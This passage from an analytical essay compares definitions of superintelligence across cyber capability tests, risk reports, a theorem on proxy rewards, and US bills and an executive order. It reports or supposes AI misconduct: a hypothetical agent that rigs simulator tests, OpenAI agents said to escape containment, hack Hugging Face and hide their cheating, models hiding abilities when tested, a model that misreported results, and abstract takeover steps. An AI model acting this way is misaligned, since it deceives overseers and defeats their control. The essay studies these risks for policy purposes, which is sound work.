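The lower threshold brings weaker models into the analysis. A model that could do $1 billion of damage, for example by wrecking one port, might exist long before one that could do hundreds of billions. The last row shows a more serious gap. Both definitions measure harm in casualties and money, so a bloodless but permanent loss of control would meet neither, although Critch and Krueger's definition of prepotent AI describes exactly that. SB 53 mentions models that evade control, but only where enough deaths, injuries or damage could follow.

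### OpenAI's "Critical" level

The Preparedness Framework sets thresholds in three areas where OpenAI thinks a model could lead to severe harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. A model is "High" in an area if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model. A Critical model also needs them during development, because someone could steal it or it could do damage inside the company.

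According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it has either of two abilities. It can find unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. A model with either ability would qualify even if nobody ever used it in an attack, so this is a power definition, though it covers only one kind of power.

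On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached this level. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, isolated the model's test environments, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. "Cannot rule out" is a cautious standard of evidence. Waiting for proof would have meant running a possibly Critical model under the old rules.

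### The Zero Energy test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has since published the strongest outside evidence on that threshold. It uses *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks built for practising attacks. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on an earlier range, which simulates a small, weakly defended company network. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

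The new range, Zero Energy, is much harder. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, which contained a weak path for the model to find, Zero Energy has no deliberate way in, so a model has to discover one its builders didn't know about or failed to close.

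| Model | Runs that broke into the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its ranges. AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both.

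The test was easier than a real attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that the models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results do not show what the public can do with them. Nobody was defending the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended.

Twelve successes in twelve runs are good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably attack this network. If its true success rate were below 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect score. But all twelve runs attacked the same network, so they are much weaker evidence about how it would do against any other. The first way of reaching the Critical level requires attacks on *many* critical systems in the real world. The runs better fit the second way, which is a new attack carried out from start to finish.

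Results on real systems are more mixed. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI security, reports running the model on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges using real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". This is a large improvement in a few months, but GPT-6 Astra may still be unable to break into many of the best-protected systems.

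An analyst working backwards also cares about the price. At $168 a run, $1 million would pay for almost 6,000 runs, so criminal gangs as well as governments could afford this kind of attack if they could get the model without its safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made twenty would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, however, and OpenAI also watches for suspicious behaviour across conversations. An attacker would also need much more than one forbidden answer to complete an attack.

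### One set of beliefs, two estimates

None of this required anyone to decide whether GPT-6.2 Astra is superintelligent. But people often state risk in terms of superintelligence, as in "if we build superintelligence, there is a 10% chance of disaster". The meaning of such a number depends heavily on the definition of superintelligence.

Consider an invented forecaster thinking about the years up to the end of 2035. The forecaster gives a 60% chance that someone will build an AI that passes an ability bar, such as outperforming large groups of experts at virtually all tasks. If that happens, there is a 30% chance that the AI will have the power to overrule humanity. If it has that power, there is a 10% chance that it will use it. The total risk is

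0.60 × 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.018, or 1.8%

Under an ability definition, an AI is superintelligent once it reaches a set level of ability, so the risk *given* superintelligence is 0.30 × 0.10, or 3%. Under a power definition, an AI is superintelligent only if it could overrule humanity, so this risk is 10%.

| | Ability definition | Power definition |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of superintelligence by the end of 2035 | 60% | 18% |
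| Risk given superintelligence | 3% | 10% |
| Total risk | 1.8% | 1.8% |

Someone who saw only the middle row would think one forecaster was three times as worried as another, although the two columns describe identical beliefs. Combining numbers from different columns is worse. A journalist who multiplied the 60% from a survey using an ability definition by the 10% from an essay using a power definition would report a total risk of 6%, more than three times what the forecaster believes. Multiplying the other two numbers, 18% and 3%, gives about 0.5%, which is too low.

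The choice of definition also affects which part of the risk estimate changes as a result of safety work. Suppose better defences cut the chance that a highly able AI could overrule humanity from 30% to 15%. Under the ability definition, the risk given superintelligence falls from 3% to 1.5%. Under the power definition, that risk stays the same, but superintelligence becomes half as likely to arrive. The total risk falls to 0.9% under both definitions.

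So far the forecaster has assumed that only an AI that passes the ability bar could overrule humanity. Now suppose that if no AI passes it, there is still a 5% chance that a narrower system like Picklock will have that power, and the same 10% chance that the power will be used. This adds 0.40 × 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.2 percentage points, which raises the total risk to 2.0%. Under the power definition, the chance of superintelligence rises to 20% and the risk given superintelligence stays at 10%, so multiplying them gives the right total. Under the ability definition, the narrow system doesn't count as superintelligent, so multiplying 60% by 3% still gives 1.8%, which leaves out a tenth of the total risk.

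An analyst who uses an ability definition can add a separate line for other dangerous AI, but has to remember to do so. How much this matters depends on how likely a narrow route is. If the 5% were 30%, the total risk would be 3.0%, and the ability definition would miss two-fifths of it. The Zero Energy result is some reason to take a narrow route seriously, since models can evidently become very good at breaking into computers while remaining unreliable at other work. But overruling humanity would take far more than breaking into one company's network.

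### When the harm is part of the definition

The forecaster could also count an AI as superintelligent only once it has overruled humanity. The chance of superintelligence would then be 2.0%, and the risk given superintelligence would be 100%. "Superintelligence would be a catastrophe" would be true by definition and therefore useless as an argument. A sceptic could accept it and reply that nobody will build superintelligence in that sense.

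Circular reasoning is harder to notice when the definition includes only part of the harm. *Characterizing the superintelligence which we are concerned about* counts an AI as superintelligent only if it is both able and motivated to outwit people. Most superintelligences would be dangerous by this definition, partly because it excludes capable AI systems that have no motive to outwit anyone. If researchers learned to build powerful AI without that motive, they would, by this definition, have prevented superintelligence rather than made it safe. The definition is still useful for identifying the systems to worry about, but it would be a mistake to cite the high risk it produces as evidence about powerful AI in general.

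OpenAI's framework and SB 53 avoid circular reasoning because they define the harm separately from the model. Whether a Critical model will cause severe harm is therefore an open question that evidence can answer either way. The reasoning could still become circular if people revise the threshold later, for example if critics decide after a year without a disaster that a model rated Critical never was. The safeguards may have worked that year, or nobody with access may have wanted to cause a disaster.

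### A theorem about ability and catastrophe

The forecaster treats the 10% chance that an AI uses its power as fixed. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that for one important kind of AI, the chance of catastrophe rises with ability, and proves a version of this under stated conditions.

The model has a designer, an agent and an environment. The designer has preferences over *outcomes*, meaning complete histories of what happens, and these are represented by a reward function r* that gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1. Nobody can write r* down exactly, so the agent gets a *proxy* reward function, r̂, which might come from a formula or from human ratings. The proxy is "consequentialist" because it depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brought them about. The agent knows exactly how its environment works and chooses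 the course of action with the highest average proxy reward.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. The first, V₀, is the best average result that an agent can get if it knows nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes. Their example is a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network, which will fall over, achieving nothing but doing no damage, so V₀ is roughly the value of the world without the AI. The second baseline, V̄, is the best average result when a supremely able agent pursues an objective unrelated to what the designer wants. A superintelligent robot told to maximise the output of a random formula might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable, so V̄ is close to zero. A result is catastrophic if its average value falls below a safety threshold, V†, somewhere between the two baselines.

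In this model, catastrophe therefore comes from competence. For example, a coding agent might maintain the software for a power grid and be scored by a proxy that rewards fewer outages and code that passes simulation tests. An agent that acts at random will rarely get a change accepted. A very able agent might notice that most outages are protective shutdowns, loosen the safety limits that trigger them, and alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes would raise both its proxy score and the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

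The designer can forbid that particular trick. The main theorem concerns how much the designer would have to specify to rule out all such tricks in advance. If the agent's average result is at least V†, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about r*:

(1/p) × D(V†, q)

Here p measures how *attainable* outcomes are. For each outcome, it takes the chance that an able agent aiming for it would succeed, averaged over the environments that might turn out to be the real one, and p is the highest such chance for any outcome. The quantity q is V̄ plus half the standard deviation of the results behind it, so it is also close to zero. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are:

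D(a, b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b))

The factor 1/p is less obvious. Suppose a traveller with a severe allergy leaves an assistant a list of safe restaurants, but only one restaurant in a thousand will be open. The list needs about a thousand names before the traveller can expect one of them to be open. Similarly, the designer does not know which outcomes the environment will allow, so the proxy has to identify safe outcomes for a huge number of contingencies.

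With V† = 0.5, q = 0.001 and p = one in a billion, D is about 4 bits and the bound is about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That is a lot of human judgement but not an impossible amount of data. Marklund and colleagues expect the true requirement to be far larger. They suggest that specifying one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. In their own simplified example, however, D depends on how rare safe outcomes are rather than on how long their descriptions are. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, about ten bits are enough to pick a safe one, however long its full description is. The requirement reaches terabytes only if safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare, and the theorem does not show that they are.

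The theorem's most doubtful assumption is that the values of different outcomes are independent, so that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. Human preferences don't fit this assumption, because someone who objects to one blackout will object to nearly all of them, and a few examples are enough to learn this. A second theorem lets outcomes within a group share the same value, but still assumes that the groups are independent. Marklund and colleagues argue that the bound would stay large if similar outcomes tend to be attainable together, and they leave other kinds of generalisation to future work. This is a large gap, because much of the argument about real AI depends on how well models generalise from human examples.

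A third theorem, which they call "Goldilocks' Law", explains why limiting ability matters. In this version, the agent chooses a mixture of actions, P, that maximises

λ × (average proxy reward) − D(P, P₀)

where P₀ is a mixture of harmless uninformed actions and D now measures how far P is from it. When λ is small, the agent stays close to P₀. When it is large, the agent pursues the proxy with almost no restraint. The theorem states that even if the designer can communicate very little, there is some proxy and some λ above zero for which the average result is *better* than V₀, provided that some of the uninformed actions are better than others. A flawed objective can thus be useful to a limited agent and disastrous for an unlimited one. The theorem doesn't give the right λ for a real system, and a developer who raised it gradually might not notice the best point until after passing it.

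The catastrophic agent in these proofs is also more able than most definitions of superintelligence require, because it knows its environment perfectly and always finds the best plan. A system could outperform every human expert and still be far less able than this agent. The theorems do not determine whether such a system would be in the useful range or the disastrous one. The theorems also assume that the designer sets the objective once. Marklund and colleagues think that an agent that kept learning what people want might do better. Many current systems stop learning before release and do not explicitly maximise anything afterwards, and the paper leaves open when such systems are safe.

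### Safety that depends on limited ability

The same issue came up when outsiders reviewed Anthropic's assessment of its own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, starts from possible catastrophes and works backwards to what could cause them. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the 186-page report considers misaligned AI (AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons.

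The argument in the section on misalignment rests on several separate claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities". Others are that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, that Anthropic's safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if some kinds of misalignment did exist, and that the report covers enough of the ways things could go wrong, as any argument of this kind must. An ability definition alone would cover only the first claim.

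The evaluation organisation METR agreed with the conclusion but not all of the reasoning. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave as their best guess that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026. Their main reason was the models' limited abilities, rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

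The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. Because a reviewer who needs a company's permission to publish has some reason to be gentle, the review's criticisms are more credible than its agreement.

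A risk estimate that is low because a model probably lacks the power to cause a catastrophe can rise quickly. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of having that power, and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. The risk is 0.1%. If the next model has a 50% chance of having that power, the risk rises to 5%, even though its aims and safeguards are no worse. The developer would then need good evidence on the points where METR found the evidence weak.

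METR had much more access to Anthropic's private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. But METR also found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research. These findings are compatible because an early warning threshold is useful only if models reach it before they become dangerous. A company that treated crossing the threshold as proof of high risk would be tempted to set it too high.

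### How wording moves the date

Forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive also depend on the definition. The invented forecaster gives a 60% chance that an AI will pass the ability bar by the end of 2035, so the median date under an ability definition is before then. The forecaster gives only a 20% chance that an AI will have the power to overrule humanity by the same date, so the median date under a power definition is later, and might be much later. Accurate reports of this forecast could therefore differ on whether the forecaster expects superintelligence by 2035.

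OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold is a real example. A forecasting question about when OpenAI would announce that it could not rule out a Critical model would have resolved on August 7, 2026. A question about when a government body would publish test results supporting such a rating would have resolved on December 1, almost four months later. A question about when a Critical model first causes severe harm would still be open.

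The gaps are wider for superintelligence, where forecasters often use different words for what they are predicting. Amadori and colleagues describe artificial superintelligence as AI that surpasses the brightest human minds in every domain, or even the combined intelligence of humanity. Those are different bars, and years could pass between them. The forecasts they collected, all from 2025 or earlier, vary just as much:

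| Forecaster | Event | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | A "country of geniuses in a datacenter" | As soon as 2026 or 2027 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | AGI | By 2027 is "strikingly plausible" |
| Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher | Superhuman intelligence | 5 to 20 years away, with 95% confidence |

Amodei gives the earliest date he thinks possible, Aschenbrenner gives a date he thinks plausible, and Bengio gives a range, which runs from 2028 to 2043 counting from 2023, when he wrote. All three could have had the same beliefs about how AI would develop. Amodei's "as soon as" gives only the early end of a range, so his date doesn't show that he expected faster progress than Bengio did.

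Amodei described the "geniuses" in his forecast as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It is already hard to say whether the forecast has come true, because that depends on which fields are relevant and how many of them count as "most". The mathematical proofs of 2026 are strong evidence that models meet the standard in mathematics, but their poor results in Epoch AI's experiment on inventing a training method suggest that they do not meet it in AI research.

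A definition based on economic growth would make the date later still. Furman's forecast for US productivity is far below the growth that some economists would require for transformative AI. Someone could consistently believe both Furman and Amodei, and would then expect a "country of geniuses" within a year or so and an ordinary economy for some time afterwards.

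## How a definition becomes a test or a law

A forecaster can start with a vague definition and sharpen it later, but an examiner who has to clear a model for release can't, and neither can a court that could send someone to prison for building it.

### Why power is hard to test

An examiner can't check whether a system meets an outcome definition until the effects arrive. A power definition should be easier to test, but only parts of it can be tested directly. AISI could build a company network and let a model attack it, but nobody can stage a test of whether a model can overrule humanity. Examiners therefore have to test the parts of a takeover and estimate from the results whether a model could carry out the whole.

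Suppose a takeover needs five steps, such as raising money, breaking into networks, copying the system to safe computers, recruiting helpers and resisting shutdown. A model succeeds at each step in 80% of tests. If the first failure would alert the defenders and end the attempt, the model's chance of completing all five is 0.8^5, or 33%. If it could try each step up to three times without alerting them, its chance would be (1 − 0.2^3)^5, or 96%. The correct estimate depends on how the defenders would react to a failure, and testing each step separately doesn't measure that.

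Realistic tests are also dangerous. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes a safety exercise in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to their assignment. Testing a model with real money, networks and staff would measure its power better than a simulation, but would also be more likely to cause the harm the test was meant to predict.

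A success shows that a model can do something, but a failure shows only that it didn't do it with those instructions and tools in that number of tries. If a model has a 1% chance of breaking into a network on each run, twelve runs will all fail 89% of the time. An attacker who could afford 300 runs would have a 95% chance of getting in at least once. Those runs would cost about $50,000 at $168 each, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on the Zero Energy range. Examiners can reduce the chance of missing an ability by paying for more runs, better tools and extra training, but they can never be sure that nobody else will get the model to do more.

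A system, even a simple one, may also behave differently when someone is testing it. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. AI agents can conceal things in more flexible ways. According to Axios, the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions.

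More tests help only if the system sometimes fails to recognise them. If it recognises half of them, at random, and hides its ability in those, it has about a one in a thousand chance of getting through ten tests undetected. If it recognises every test, no number of tests will reveal its ability. This is a bigger problem for the definition of prepotent AI than for most power definitions, because prepotence depends on what a system *would* do after deployment. One success can prove that a system has an ability, but good behaviour in any number of tests can't prove that it will continue to behave well.

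Rule-makers therefore use proxies. Traffic laws do the same when they set a limit on the alcohol in a driver's blood instead of waiting to see who crashes. A proxy can be wrong in both directions:

| Proxy for the power to overrule humanity | A system that meets it without the power | A system that has the power without meeting it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute above a threshold | A huge model that only forecasts weather | An efficient model whose developer used less compute |
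| High scores on expert exams | A model that has memorised the answers | Picklock |
| Breaking into a test network | A model that succeeds only when nobody is defending | A system that gets its way by persuasion |

Some proxies also get worse once a rule depends on them. Drivers can't easily lower their blood alcohol without becoming safer, but an AI company can stop a training run just below a compute threshold or prepare a model for the particular questions on an exam.

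### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

In September 2025, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). The bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for "advanced" AI systems, which it defines as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and the model. Anyone who refused, or who released an advanced system without complying, would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

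S. 2938 also defines artificial superintelligence. An AI qualifies if it has, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", *all* of three characteristics. Each one concerns what the AI can enable "a device or software" to do:

- *Autonomy*: work effectively by itself for long stretches in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
- *Human-level ability*: match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks, including decision-making, learning and adapting.
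- *Self-modification*: potentially show a capacity to change or improve its own functions, in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight" and that pose substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity.

The definition in S. 2938 uses the word "enable", so it covers what a model lets an outside program do. A bare model therefore still counts even if it can act only through a program with memory and tools. This addresses a problem with ARC-AGI-3, where an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning affected its score.

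The word "easily" is less helpful, because removing a model's safeguards might take a week of extra training and $50,000, which is easy for a company but impossible for most individuals. An examiner could apply the word consistently only if regulators specified a budget, a deadline and a level of skill.

The second characteristic requires an AI only to *match* people, and the bill doesn't specify which people. That is closer to Genewein and colleagues' standard for AGI than to their standard for superintelligence. S. 2938 would therefore count a system no more intelligent than a typical person as superintelligent, as long as it could also work alone and rewrite itself.

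The third characteristic is partly a power definition. The words "potentially" and "plausibly" make it easy to meet, since almost any system that writes good code might one day alter its own. But the change must also pose "substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity", so a developer could argue that its safeguards keep the risk low and its system therefore isn't superintelligent. Whether the system met the definition would then depend on how well the safeguards worked, which was one of the things the tests were supposed to find out.

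S. 2938 excludes Picklock, which can do only one kind of task, because all three characteristics are necessary. Archive, the system that outperforms experts, would probably count even though it is on a disconnected disk in a safe, as long as someone could easily give it the means to retrain itself.

These ambiguities matter less than they might, because meeting the definition wouldn't make a system illegal or trigger a penalty. The Department of Energy would use the definition when advising Congress on whether AI could reach superintelligence, and on options for managing it, "including potential nationalization". Even a vague term can start a useful argument in an advisory report. The duties and fines depend on training compute, so a superintelligent system trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would fall outside the programme.

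The programme would also collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents". These include "scheming behavior", which covers a system that hides its true capabilities or tries to subvert oversight. The bill calls for blind evaluations and adversarial testing, which could help detect it. Adverse incidents also include any "loss-of-control scenario", which can include a system operating beyond the scope its designers intended. A recipe chatbot that helped a child with algebra would meet that description, so examiners would themselves have to separate harmless cases from dangerous ones.

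The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's commentary *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) strongly supports the bill but criticises it for not requiring disclosure before training or internal use. Superintelligence could be dangerous inside the company that built it, and the bill's release ban applies only when a system leaves the developer's custody. The bill is slightly stronger than this criticism suggests, because it counts a company as a developer once it takes "steps to initiate a training run", and developers must answer the department's requests. Still, the department would have to know what to ask for. It is also unclear whether a system can count as advanced before its training has passed 10^26 operations.

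Senator Blackburn's office has summarised a broader proposal that includes an evaluation programme with the same name, and in the same department, as the one in this bill. Most of that proposal is about other subjects, such as children's safety online.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In early September 2026, a year after S. 2938, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a plan to ban superintelligence permanently, and they unveiled the bill on September 23. It would also pause work on other advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence to write the rules for ending the pause. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but that it is unlikely to pass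 in a Republican-controlled Congress.

The definition in Sanders and Casar's bill has an ability part and a power part, and a system that meets either one would be illegal. The wording of the ability part in their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, differs from later descriptions by ABC News, Roll Call (*AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026) and Stan (*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026).

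| Version | Ability part | Power part |
|---|---|---|
| Early summary | Matches or exceeds people across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or easily could after modification | Able to plan and execute humanity's disempowerment, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government |
| Stan | Beats people in most domains or tasks | Able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment |
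| ABC News | Exceeds human cognitive ability | Able to plan and execute humanity's destruction or disempowerment |
| Roll Call | Exceeds human cognition across domains | Capable of destroying humanity |

All three reporters paraphrase the bill, so small differences in their wording probably mean little. But all three use "exceeds" or "beats", and none mentions matching.

Archive would be illegal under every version in the table because it beats the best experts at everything. Locking it away would not make it legal, since the ban covers developing superintelligence as well as deploying it. Under the early summary, the new department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, presumably including one stored on a disk in a safe.

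Picklock is too narrow to meet the ability part. It might meet the power part, but that part requires a system to be able to both plan and execute humanity's disempowerment. Picklock can execute it but may need a human operator to do most of the planning. A court could therefore find that Picklock is not an illegal AI system, even though Picklock and its operator could together dictate terms to governments. SB 53 avoids this gap because its test is whether a model would "materially contribute" to a catastrophe.

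The early summary's example of undermining the US government could make the power part much broader. Leaking secrets or spreading false rumours might undermine a government without coming anywhere near disempowering humanity. The example makes sense only if the undermining must be severe enough to disempower humanity. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer would surely disagree about when it was that severe.

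### "Match" or "exceed"

The early wording would ban a system that performed exactly as well as people in every domain, and the later wording would not. The early version therefore banned AGI, which several companies are openly trying to build, but called it superintelligence. The later version permits human-level AI but still bans systems far less capable than "superintelligence" usually implies, because it applies even when a system exceeds human performance by a trivial amount.

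The choice of word also affects what a prosecutor has to prove. Suppose examiners give a system and a group of people the same 100 tasks, and the system does better on 55 of them. The 95% confidence interval for its true share of wins runs from about 45% to 65%. Because that range includes 50%, the result doesn't show that the system exceeds people. With 400 tasks and the same 55% share, the interval would just exclude 50%.

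To prove that a system *matches* people, the prosecutor would also need to know how close counts as a match. If the law counted any true share above 40%, the original 100 tasks would be enough to convict, but the early summary gives no such figure. Under either wording, the verdict also depends on whether the system is compared with average adults or specialists.

The word "most" also matters, because a system could outperform people across a broad range of domains without doing so in most of them. So does the phrase "domains or tasks". If four domains on a list of ten contained 60% of all the tasks, a system that beat people at everything in those four and nothing else would beat them at most tasks but not in most domains. The "or" suggests that this would be enough. Whoever wrote the list could therefore change the result through how they divided domains into tasks, for example by splitting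 mathematics into twenty tasks and nursing into two.

### Precursor characteristics

Under a ban on developing superintelligence, examiners can measure what a system can do only after some training, and by then the developer may already have broken the law. A company that aimed for a system just below human level could overshoot by accident. The law therefore needs warning signs that appear earlier.

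The bill calls these "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. It is less clear what would happen to a system that had them, because Roll Call reports that Casar highlighted a ban on such systems, whereas Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign that regulators should watch for. Such a ban would probably affect more systems than the ban on superintelligence itself, because a model can have any of these abilities long before it exceeds people in most domains.

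Each of them also needs a threshold. An agent can modify its functions in a small way, by editing its own list of instructions, or in a very large one, by designing and training its successor. Claude Fable 5 reported that its training technique had improved performance when it hadn't, which might count as deceiving humans or merely as a false statement.

Regulators have to choose how to measure uplift. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of building a weapon from 0.1% to 1%, and an expert's from 40% to 50%. The novice's chance has grown tenfold and the expert's by a quarter. But if a thousand novices and a hundred experts try, the model adds about nine successes among the novices and ten among the experts. A rule based on ratios would treat the novices as the main danger, while one based on expected successes would treat the two groups as about equally dangerous.

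Precursors will flag many systems that would never have become superintelligent. That may be acceptable in exchange for an early warning, but they can also miss dangerous systems. Picklock can seize a country's power grid, yet it has none of the three characteristics that Roll Call lists. It can hardly deceive anyone because it can't write a letter, it has no knowledge of weapons, and it cannot change itself. A list based on ways of causing harm would need a separate entry for cyberattacks.

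### Executive Order 14434

While Sanders and Casar wanted to ban superintelligence, President Trump adopted the word for all AI. He said he would use it because "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", Roll Call reported. On September 29, 2026, he signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in letters, websites, reports and other documents that are not laws.

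*Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the order defines super intelligence (SI) using an existing legal definition of AI. SI includes any machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. This covers spam filters, which decide where to put an email, and satnavs, which recommend routes.

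This is the easiest of the legal definitions to apply, because nobody has to compare the system with people or estimate what it could do. For the same reason, it can't help anyone tell a dangerous system from a harmless one. The order wasn't meant to do that, and it changes the words the government uses while leaving existing laws, regulations and contracts as they were.

The order's change in vocabulary may lead to a change in law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until November 28, to draft a legal definition. The draft is supposed to include possible changes to the existing definition of AI. If Congress put the order's broad meaning into law, "superintelligence" in one statute could cover every spam filter, while the Sanders–Casar bill would send people to prison for building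 something with nearly the same name. Wiley warns that federal terms could diverge from those in state laws, industry standards and companies' own policies.

The borrowed definition also refers to "human-defined objectives", as does S. 2938's definition of AI. Someone could argue that a system that chose its own goals and ignored everyone else's was not legally AI, and so could not be artificial superintelligence. A court would probably reject this argument, because such a system may still be *able* to pursue a goal that people give it. Drafters could prevent the argument by deleting "human-defined".

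### Training compute as a proxy

Both bills use the number of operations in a training run to decide which advanced systems to regulate. This measure is appealing because a developer knows the approximate figure before training starts, and an inspector can check it with simple multiplication, without testing the model. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If a company runs 100,000 of them at 40% of that speed, it will reach 10^25 operations in about three days and 10^26 in about a month.

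The thresholds differ by a factor of ten. S. 2938 covers systems whose training took more than 10^26 operations, while the Sanders–Casar pause applies from 10^25. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore be subject to the pause but not to the testing programme in S. 2938.

Kaplan said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 operations. S. 2938 would not have treated those models as advanced, which is a serious problem for the higher threshold because the bill is plainly meant to cover systems from leading developers such as Anthropic. Kaplan gave only an upper limit, so the statement doesn't show how many of the models would have fallen under the pause. The most capable ones may also have used more than 10^26 operations.

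A fixed threshold tends to become less useful as training methods improve. Suppose a model with some dangerous ability takes 3 × 10^26 operations to train today, and better methods cut that number to a third every year. After one year, a model with the same ability would take exactly 10^26 operations, and S. 2938 would no longer cover it. After a little over three years, it would take fewer than 10^25, and the pause would no longer cover it either.

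S. 2938 allows the Secretary of Energy to propose a new definition, but the change takes effect only after a joint resolution of Congress becomes law. This gives elected politicians control over who has to comply, but it would also make it hard to keep the definition current when the technology could outgrow it within a year.

Developers and regulators could also disagree about what to count. S. 2938 does not specify whether the total includes failed experiments or the operations another model used to generate training data. A company could use 10^27 operations to train a large model it never releases, then use 10^24 to train a small one to imitate it. If only the second run counts, the small model is far below the threshold, even though it may have learned much of what the large one could do. The text covers people who "substantially modify" an advanced system, but it does not specify whether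 to add their operations to the original developer's.

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that compute only decides which systems examiners should test, and that the tests determine which are dangerous. S. 2938 works roughly like this. The approach is reasonable, since a simple first screen can produce many false alarms if a better test follows. But a dangerous system below the threshold would never be tested. A lower threshold would miss fewer of these systems but require testing more harmless ones. Regulators could also apply the rules to every model trained by a company that spends more than a set amount on AI computing each year. A company that developed better training methods would still be covered unless it also cut its spending.

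### Six definitions and the models of December 2026

By December 2026, the strongest public models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Whether they are superintelligent depends on whom one asks:

| Definition | Verdict | Main evidence | What remains undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's bar: beats large groups of experts at virtually all tasks | No | Their predecessors, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, could not match one published training method | How many separate fields AI already leads |
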